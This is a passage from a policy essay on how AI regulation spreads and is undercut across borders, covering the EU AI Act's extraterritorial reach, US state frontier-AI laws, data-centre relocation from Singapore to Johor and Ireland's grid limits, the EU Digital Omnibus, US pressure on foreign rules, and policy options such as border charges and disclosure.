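The AI Act imposes duties and penalties on companies outside the EU for what they do to people inside it, rather than relying on them to comply voluntarily. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, therefore separates this kind of extraterritorial law from Bradford's market mechanism. The Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. It also covers a system that runs elsewhere if people use its output in the EU. A company in Texas that uses AI to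 rank job applicants for a Spanish employer would have to comply.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of all general-purpose models, except some open-source developers, must also document how their models work. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

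The Act has a weaker legal basis for applying its copyright rules abroad. It requires developers to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, and its preamble extends this requirement to models trained anywhere. But a preamble isn't binding by itself, and copyright law normally applies only within the borders of the place that made it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies could use this ambiguity to train abroad and limit how far the Act applies to them, while still selling the model in Europe.

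Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects that compliance costs and possible fines fall mostly on American companies, the leading suppliers to the EU, and could help China catch up. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Within the EU, the Act binds Chinese and American developers equally, so neither gains an advantage there from lax rules at home. The objection is stronger outside Europe. A Chinese company that earns little in the EU can ignore the Act at less risk than Google can, and then compete with Google in Brazil or India without having paid to comply.

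### Three forecasts and the record so far

Before the AI Act became law, researchers tried to predict how far it would spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were the most confident. They expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act, above all its rules for "high-risk" systems, which they estimated made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They expected developers to often sell the European version everywhere, because making a separate non-European version may require them to split the product early and maintain two sets of software. They thought this most likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

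They also expected other governments to copy the Act because it would seem well made, because copying it would make trade with Europe easier, or because the EU would press them to. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy it.

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected the Act to have less influence abroad. He agreed that it would affect goods such as machinery made for other markets, because running two production lines costs more than running one. But the companies that make these goods also sit on the international bodies that write technical standards, so the EU would not decide the details alone. LinkedIn would find it hard to keep a separate European algorithm because its members form one worldwide network, while a firm that builds hiring software for one client at a time could follow the Act only in Europe. He expected websites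 everywhere to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice costs almost nothing.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also predicted a limited spread, and worried that the rules that did spread would protect rights poorly. The EU wrote the Act as a product-safety law, partly because its treaties give it broad powers over the internal market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. Product-safety law treats risk as the chance of harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might crush a hand, but badly for harms to rights that are hard to quantify or that build up from many small decisions.

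The EU's AI Act is written as a product-safety law, which could weaken the spread of its standards in two ways. If another country protects rights more directly, meeting the EU's rules no longer satisfies that country's law, and the EU loses the advantage of being the strictest. If other countries copy the Act, they also copy its gaps, so a hiring system could pass every technical test and still shut out some groups of applicants.

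By late 2026, few governments had copied the EU AI Act's obligations. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the country that had followed it most visibly, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce its laws. Norway, a close partner of the EU, was adopting the Act itself. Canada's similar bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's AI law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but requires no outside audit before launch. Its largest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the AI Act's is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be €700 million for a company with sales of €10 billion.

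Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU, as they stood in July 2026. Sixteen addressed at least three of the four areas studied, including risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The survey leaves out the United States and China, so it can't be used to tell whether either had copied the Act.

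Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that privacy was an old problem with familiar remedies when the GDPR came in, while governments are still unsure how to regulate AI. He expects them to try different approaches and learn from one another, with the EU as one source of ideas among several.

Evidence on companies is harder to find because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties on which Siegmann and Anderljung based most of their forecast (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023, before the Act became law, and others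 soon followed, so the code may have recorded and tightened what these companies already did. Engler's forecast looks closest so far, though nobody can judge his prediction for high-risk products yet.

### Labour standards through supply chains

Labelling chatbots for European consumers does little for Kenyan data workers, who could benefit more from a duty on the company that buys their labour. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses, including unsafe conditions and unfair pay, in their own operations and at their suppliers, and to prevent or remedy those they find.

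Since its revision in 2026, the directive has covered foreign companies with annual sales of more than €1.5 billion in the EU, a threshold that Google, Microsoft and Meta exceed many times over. Companies must comply from July 2029, and regulators will be able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

This route avoids one weakness of the Brussels effect. An image labelled in Nairobi helps to train a model that the client sells in every market, so the client can't easily limit good conditions to the workers who do the "European" share of the work. The directive would also apply to foreign clients even if Kenya passed the bill shielding them from workers' claims in Kenyan courts.

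The duty has limits. The revision dropped an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so workers would depend on each member state's law. A worried client might also leave a country instead of improving conditions there. The directive requires companies to try to fix a problem first, but if the client leaves, workers can lose their jobs, as happened at Sama in Nairobi. The directive also doesn't cover developers with smaller European sales.

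### California, New York and Illinois

The Brussels effect resembles an older American pattern that scholars called the California effect. California's strict environmental and consumer rules sometimes became the standard for the whole country because manufacturers wanted to make one version of each product. Three US states have now passed laws on the most powerful AI models.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Schwab and colleagues cite a study comparing the law with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses.

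New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's law takes effect on the same day and from 2028 will require annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

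About a fifth of Americans live in these three states, and few developers would give up those customers. California also has more leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they are based there. Compliance with the laws is also hard to limit to one place. A developer can't have its safety practices audited only for customers in Chicago, and once it publishes a safety framework, people in Berlin or Nairobi can read it too.

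Bradford noted that when governments are strict about different things, a company that can't separate its markets may end up meeting a tougher standard than any one of them requires. A developer that sells in all three states will have to report incidents by New York's deadline and submit to Illinois's audits. Unless the federal government overrides the states, the combined requirements could become the working national standard without an act of Congress.

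That weakens the claim that lax American rules give American developers an advantage, at least for frontier safety. It also supports part of Lehane's complaint, since these laws are easier to enforce against a company in San Francisco than one in Hangzhou. But the extra burden is probably small. Writing a report or paying an auditor costs far less than training a frontier model, and none of the three laws requires a developer to give up data or electricity.

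### Who pays for exported rules

Critics say that the EU's rules impose costs on the countries that adopt them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls this "regulatory imperialism". Poorer countries have fewer trained regulators, and their small companies have less money for compliance, so copying the GDPR costs them more relative to their means. They may also get little in return. When ITIF wrote, the Commission had granted adequacy status to 16 places, of which only Argentina and Uruguay were in the global South. Kenya, India and South Africa had adopted GDPR-style laws without receiving it. Brazil gained adequacy status only in January 2026, more than five years after its law took effect.

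ITIF's figures on economic damage are less convincing. It cites a study that linked tighter restrictions on data to a 9.1 per cent fall in South Africa's gross output and a 3.7 per cent fall in productivity between 2013 and 2018. The main duties in South Africa's privacy law didn't take effect until 2020, so the study can't show the effects of a GDPR-style law. ITIF also blames the GDPR for rules that force companies to store data domestically. The GDPR restricts transfers abroad but has no general requirement to keep data in the EU.

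Bradford replies that the EU's influence is mostly a by-product of rules it wrote for its own market, and that foreign companies remain free not to sell there. This is a better answer to the charge that the EU imposes its rules on other countries than to the charge that it ignores their interests. EU officials have also openly sought global influence. When the GDPR took effect, the justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, said, "We want to set the global standard". Poorer countries often have no part in writing the rules. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, helped to negotiate its AI treaty, and none of them was African.

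People in poorer countries need protection too. In 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the scans, relying on the data protection law that ITIF criticises for borrowing heavily from the GDPR. Without that law, the project might have kept the data.

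Copying the EU can also let a small country set strict rules with less risk of driving developers away. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers that Schwab and colleagues found. A developer could stay away rather than make a special effort for either market, but it has much less reason to do so if the two countries' rules match those it already follows in Europe.

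## How stricter standards are undercut

A developer that leaves Europe loses its European customers, but it can put a data centre in one country and serve users in another. Singapore is one of the best-documented cases of data centres moving after a government restricted them.

Singapore has little land and no large rivers, and data centres use a lot of water and electricity. In five years the government approved 14 of them on state land, totalling 768 megawatts (MW), up from 307 MW in the previous five years, according to *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) from the trade ministry (MTI). In 2019 the government told the industry that it would pause new data centres on state land. By January 2022, when about 1,000 MW was in operation, it had finished its review and said it would be "more selective" in future (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022).

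The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. It had almost no data centre capacity in 2020 but about 80 per cent of Malaysia's total in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research organisation AMRO. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion and names Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors. The figures for 2026 come from an analysis by the credit rating agency Fitch, published in Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

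| | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Pause begins | Almost no capacity |
| 2021–22 | About 1,000 MW operating; pause ends | Investment arrives |
| 2024 | Plans at least 300 MW more | 397 MW operating |
| Mid-2026 | Provisionally awards 200 MW | 1,110 MW operating, 602 MW under construction, 2,486 MW planned |

### Why companies chose Johor

Singapore's limits probably account for much, but not all, of Johor's growth. Before the pause, Singapore approved about 154 MW a year. At that pace it would have approved another 460 MW during the three years of the pause, or about 800 MW by August 2026 after subtracting what it did allocate. If all of that had gone to Johor, it would account for between 40 and 70 per cent of the capacity operating there. Worldwide demand for computing also grew, so some companies would have built in Johor anyway.

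Companies had many reasons to choose Johor that were unrelated to lax rules. AMRO lists Malaysia's low electricity prices, plentiful water, low earthquake risk, and proximity to Singapore's undersea cables and engineers. A tax allowance lets new companies deduct 60 or 100 per cent of their capital spending. Electricity prices have become less of an attraction since a tariff change in July 2025, which AMRO expects to raise data centres' bills by 10 to 14 per cent. An analyst at S&P Global Ratings says investment keeps coming because Johor is close to Singapore, even as its cost advantage narrows (Lim (2026), in *Johor’s proximity to Singapore remains key to drive data centre investments*).

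If lax rules had been the main attraction, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam should have done better. AMRO describes their rules for data centres as more fragmented than Malaysia's, with fewer sustainability requirements. The Indonesian island of Batam is also a short ferry ride from Singapore but has attracted far less. AMRO lists confidence in Malaysia's legal enforcement, especially on data privacy, among the country's attractions.

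Johor was still more permissive than Singapore in that it let companies build. Singapore's pause limited how much could be built, so even a very efficient data centre could not get state land. Johor also had few rules specific to data centres during the early boom. The Malaysia head of Equinix, an American data centre operator, told Reuters that two years earlier the conversation "was just about building capacity".

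### Malaysia's own limits

Johor began to tighten its rules once the boom strained its resources. It rejected about 30 per cent of data centre applications from June to October 2024, mostly because the companies had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. Malaysia issued national guidelines on planning, energy efficiency and water use at the end of that year. In November 2025 Johor stopped approving the two most basic tiers of data centre, which can use up to 50 million litres of water a day (The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025)). In February 2026 residents protested against a data centre complex in the south of the state.

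By November 2026 Johor had approved 21 million litres of treated water a day for 19 data centres, which had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). AMRO estimates that 100 MW of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres a day, so the approved amount would cool only about 500 MW by ordinary methods. Companies must cool the rest in other ways. The Chinese operator ZDATA says it uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed circuit that reuses its water. Porter and van der Linde predicted this response, although nobody has shown that it saves the companies money.

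Malaysia's limits on data centres are looser for AI than for other computing. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the country had stopped approving data centres that came only for cheaper water and energy, but that a project bringing advanced technology and AI "is easily approved" (WaterTechOnline's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits*).

So far the region's governments have mostly tightened their rules. Singapore kept its limits after losing projects to Johor, and in September 2026 its digital ministry reported a new bill that would set compulsory sustainability standards for all data centres (MDDI (2026)). Johor became stricter while it was still growing. Competition seems to have centred on tax breaks and fast approval. Thailand may be the next test, as an analyst at the property firm Savills sees developers becoming more interested in it while Malaysia tightens its scrutiny. It is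 too early to tell whether that interest will lead to construction, or whether Malaysia would relax its rules in response.

The move has not given Malaysia an advantage in AI. AMRO estimates that only about 30 per cent of the value created by construction stays in the country, and that a typical data centre has 30 to 50 permanent jobs. Foreign cloud companies, mostly American and Chinese, own or rent much of the computing power.

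Chinese companies may have had a stronger legal reason to use Malaysia. American restrictions stopped them from buying the best AI chips, so they reportedly rented them in South-east Asian data centres. This is regulatory arbitrage, but the rule they avoided is an export control, not a privacy, environmental or labour rule. On 24 November 2026 Washington blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related entities, and Malaysia told data centre operators not to serve them. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that a former manager of a Malaysian project estimates that up to half of the capacity already signed for in the region "may not happen" because of the new rules. If the manager is right, that part of the boom depended on a gap in American rules.

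### Ireland's grid limits

Ireland restricted data centres because its grid was running short of power. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if the electricity system could cope. The regulator said it did not want a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry thinks the criteria were so demanding that they amounted to one (William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*).

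The final policy, of December 2025, lets large data centres connect to the grid again if they provide new generation or storage, on site or nearby. Within six years of connecting, they must also match 80 per cent of their yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

Data centres in Ireland kept using more power under the limits. Their consumption rose by 10 per cent to 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, which was 23 per cent of the country's metered electricity, up from 5 per cent in 2015 (Irish Examiner, *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*, 2026). Sites with existing connections can grow into the capacity they already hold, so the restrictions probably affect plans for new sites first. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) describes how access to power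 and the grid has reshaped the market.

Companies that leave Dublin because they can't get power are not necessarily looking for laxer rules. A company that chooses Frankfurt or Paris is still subject to the GDPR and the EU's carbon price, and Germany also limits wasted energy by law. High electricity prices had not kept data centres out of Ireland before, so lack of power explains the shift better than price or environmental standards, although the new renewable duty may change that.

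### When strict rules attract data centres

Some strict rules bring data centres into a country. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) studied laws that restrict sending personal data abroad, using data from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to grade each country's law on a seven-point scale and checked a sample by hand. They then compared 63 countries that adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR's with countries that had not yet done so or never did.

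In countries with total GDP above the median, a stricter law led to about 1.2 more new data centres a year, an increase of 40 per cent. There was no clear effect in smaller economies. Across all countries, the estimated increase was 0.8 a year, but the margin of error included zero. Cryptocurrency-mining data centres, which handle no personal data, did not increase, which supports the idea that the law caused the growth in other data centres.

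Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain this with a model in which the law forces companies to do at least a share ω of their computing at home. If computing costs p_R abroad and a higher price p_L at home, the average price a company pays is

p = p_R + (p_L − p_R)ω

Suppose computing costs 1.00 abroad and 1.20 at home, and a new law raises ω from 0.2 to 0.5. The average price rises from 1.04 to 1.10. If demand falls by about 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, a company that bought 100 units now buys 89, but it buys about 45 of them at home, up from 20. Domestic data centres gain, while the companies that use them pay more and compute less. This could reconcile the result with Demirer and colleagues' finding that European firms stored and processed less data after the GDPR.

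The study counts sites rather than megawatts, so a small data centre built for compliance is weighted the same as a huge one built for training AI. It found no sign that neighbouring countries lost data centres, but it didn't test for moves between distant regions, such as from Europe to the United States. EU countries also adopted the GDPR together, which leaves few unaffected neighbours for comparison. Still, the result suggests that a government can keep some computing at home by regulating the data. Limits on land, water or power can't do this, because companies can avoid them by building abroad.

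### The EU's Digital Omnibus

A government can also weaken its own rules because it fears losing business. The main recent example in AI is the EU's Digital Omnibus, two bills the European Commission proposed in November 2025, one to amend the AI Act and the other to amend the GDPR and related laws.

The AI amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. According to the *National Law Review*, it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used for sensitive decisions such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude pictures of real people.

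The Commission's GDPR bill had not become law when the AI amendment took effect. It would count data as personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. It would also confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and would let them keep some sensitive data in a training set if removing it would take disproportionate effort. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data.

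The proposal on legitimate interests would change less than the narrower definition of personal data, because the Board had already accepted legitimate interests as a basis for AI training in 2024. The narrower definition could remove whole datasets from the law's scope.

Three explanations for the Omnibus are competitiveness fears, lobbying and a lack of readiness. The lack of readiness explains a good part of the delay to the AI Act. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and many national governments were late to name their regulators. The Commission postponed the duties that depended most on those standards and left the rules for general-purpose models in force.

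But readiness can't explain the GDPR proposals, because that law had applied for more than seven years. Fears about competitiveness explain them better. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economy named the GDPR and the AI Act among the burdens on technology companies. Abiri notes that the Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a leader in AI also stressed competitiveness.

Lobbying is harder to separate from these fears because companies make the same argument. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a shorter delay four months later. That proposal could reflect successful lobbying or a late admission that the standards would not be ready. If the EU postpones the duties again in 2027 after the standards are finished, unfinished standards will no longer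 be a good explanation.

Threats to leave are weak evidence of what companies would do. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI still sells its products there. The EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems before any company had lost a customer because of them, so it was reacting to predicted harm to its industry.

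### Pressure from Washington

The United States also pushes other governments to loosen their rules. Brian Chen called this the "Washington effect" in a 2025 essay that Abiri cites. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that his government considered unfair to American companies.

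This pressure has worked most clearly on Canada. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. But a tax on revenue doesn't protect third parties from harm, and Canada depends on American trade far more than the EU does.

In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The EU continued to enforce its rules, fining Google €2.95 billion in September over its advertising business and X €120 million in December under its law on online platforms. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

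The Omnibus came three months after the August threat, so American pressure may have contributed to it. The Commission denied that its digital rules were up for negotiation, and European companies wanted many of the same changes, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure mattered. Threats may also discourage governments from proposing rules, and any laws prevented this way cannot be counted.

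Limits on chip exports may be a stronger threat than tariffs. A country that loses access to advanced chips can't easily replace them, as the Malaysian case shows.

In the United States, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, and supporters argued that the country would otherwise lose the race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Congress also left a similar measure out of its annual defence bill that December.

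In an executive order, Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, but the final version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies had lobbied against the bill for months, so the order was at most one reason for the change. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, and in late November both laws were still due to take effect.

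Congress could override state laws without weakening protection by replacing them with an equally strict national law, which would answer the industry's complaint about having to follow many different rules. The ten-year ban would have removed state rules without putting anything comparable in their place.

### Conditions on market access

A government can protect a strict standard by requiring everyone who sells in its market to meet it. For AI, this works best when a regulator can check compliance in the product or the company, for example through test results or incident reports. A developer then gains nothing by relocating, since it must still meet the same standard to sell there. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's results are consistent with this, because companies subject to data-transfer rules seem to have built more capacity inside the country.

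Conditions on market access work less well against harms that leave no trace in the product. European regulators can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its power came from a turbine with pollution controls. They would have to inspect a site in Mississippi or rely on documents from its owner. Public buyers could ask for such documents when buying cloud services, and a large contract would give suppliers a reason to provide them. Small countries have less leverage, and even large economies risk US retaliation.

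Governments that control a scarce input have more power than those that control only access to customers. The United States could in principle allow advanced chips to be sold only to data centres that meet environmental standards, and Malaysia's quick response to the blacklist suggests that operators would comply. But Washington uses chip controls for security, and the current administration is trying to loosen environmental rules.

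### Border charges

The EU's carbon levy on imports such as steel and cement is meant to stop foreign producers from gaining an advantage by paying no carbon price. A similar charge on AI would have to cover the electricity used to train a model and to answer European users.

The carbon charge would be small. Even for power from China's coal-heavy grid, the EU's carbon price would add only 0.5 to 1.5 cents to the cost of generating a million tokens, a small fraction of what developers charge. Training a model for 90 days on 100 MW of power from modern gas plants would emit about 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost about €6 million at €75 a tonne. Companies that spend billions on chips could easily pay this, so the charge is unlikely to change where they build.

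An EU charge on the emissions from AI services would also be hard to collect. Steel passes through customs and comes from an identifiable factory, whereas a request to a chatbot can go to any of several data centres. A company could send its European requests to a site with clean power and serve everyone else from one with dirty power, without reducing its total emissions. To prevent this, the EU could base the charge on a company's average emissions, but it would then need audited figures for data centres worldwide.

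A carbon charge would also not account for the local harm. The soot and nitrogen oxides from xAI's turbines in Southaven affect people living nearby, while the money from a European levy would go to European treasuries. Even a charge equal to the harm would not have made xAI wait for its permit, because the time it saved was worth far more. Requiring pollution controls before the turbines start running would protect the neighbours better.

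### Shared minimum standards

If neighbouring governments agree on a minimum standard, a developer can't push one of them below it by threatening to go to another. In the two-country game, both governments did better when both stayed strict, but neither could trust the other to do so. An agreement can solve this if each government can see whether the other is complying.

Singapore and Johor would be a good place to try common standards. They already have a joint special economic zone, and both set or plan standards for data centres' energy and water use. A common limit on water per megawatt would be easy to measure, but it would eventually need to cover Thailand and Indonesia too, or developers might go there. Because Singapore and Malaysia became stricter without any agreement, their governments may need less persuading than the game implies.

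The EU shows that shared rules can hold across many countries, but it has courts and regulators to enforce them, and other regions rarely have these. Governments may also agree on a standard so low that it changes nothing, as the weak wording on privacy in the Trans-Pacific Partnership suggests. A minimum standard for the most powerful AI models would need few participants, since most of the developers are American or Chinese. But both countries would have to join, and a promise to test models is harder to verify than water use.

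### Disclosure of energy and water use

Requiring data centres to publish their energy and water use costs little and does not prevent construction. It could help residents and officials bargain for better terms before building starts. The property firm JLL estimates that 57 per cent of projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, with residents' objections among the causes. Since a month's delay can cost a large site hundreds of millions of dollars, developers have a strong reason to avoid disputes with residents.

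Disclosure fails when the figures are late, incomplete or impossible to compare. Ireland's new policy includes annual reports from data centres, but the country's statistics office still has to identify them partly by searching for the names of known operators, because its source data don't list data centres separately (CSO). Since 2024 the EU has required data centres above a certain size to report their energy and water use, but it publishes only aggregate figures.

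Malaysia's official figures on data centres can be confusing. The centres were drawing 1,374 MW in August 2026 out of 2,346 MW in their contracts, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026). The government had approved 12,300 MW of supply by then (The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026)), and in November a minister put the combined maximum demand of 117 data centres at about 23,500 MW. Each figure measures something different, and quoting only the largest would overstate August consumption by a factor of about 17. Johor's figure of 21 million litres of water a day is a total for 19 sites, so people in a village next to one of them can't tell from it how much water that site may take.
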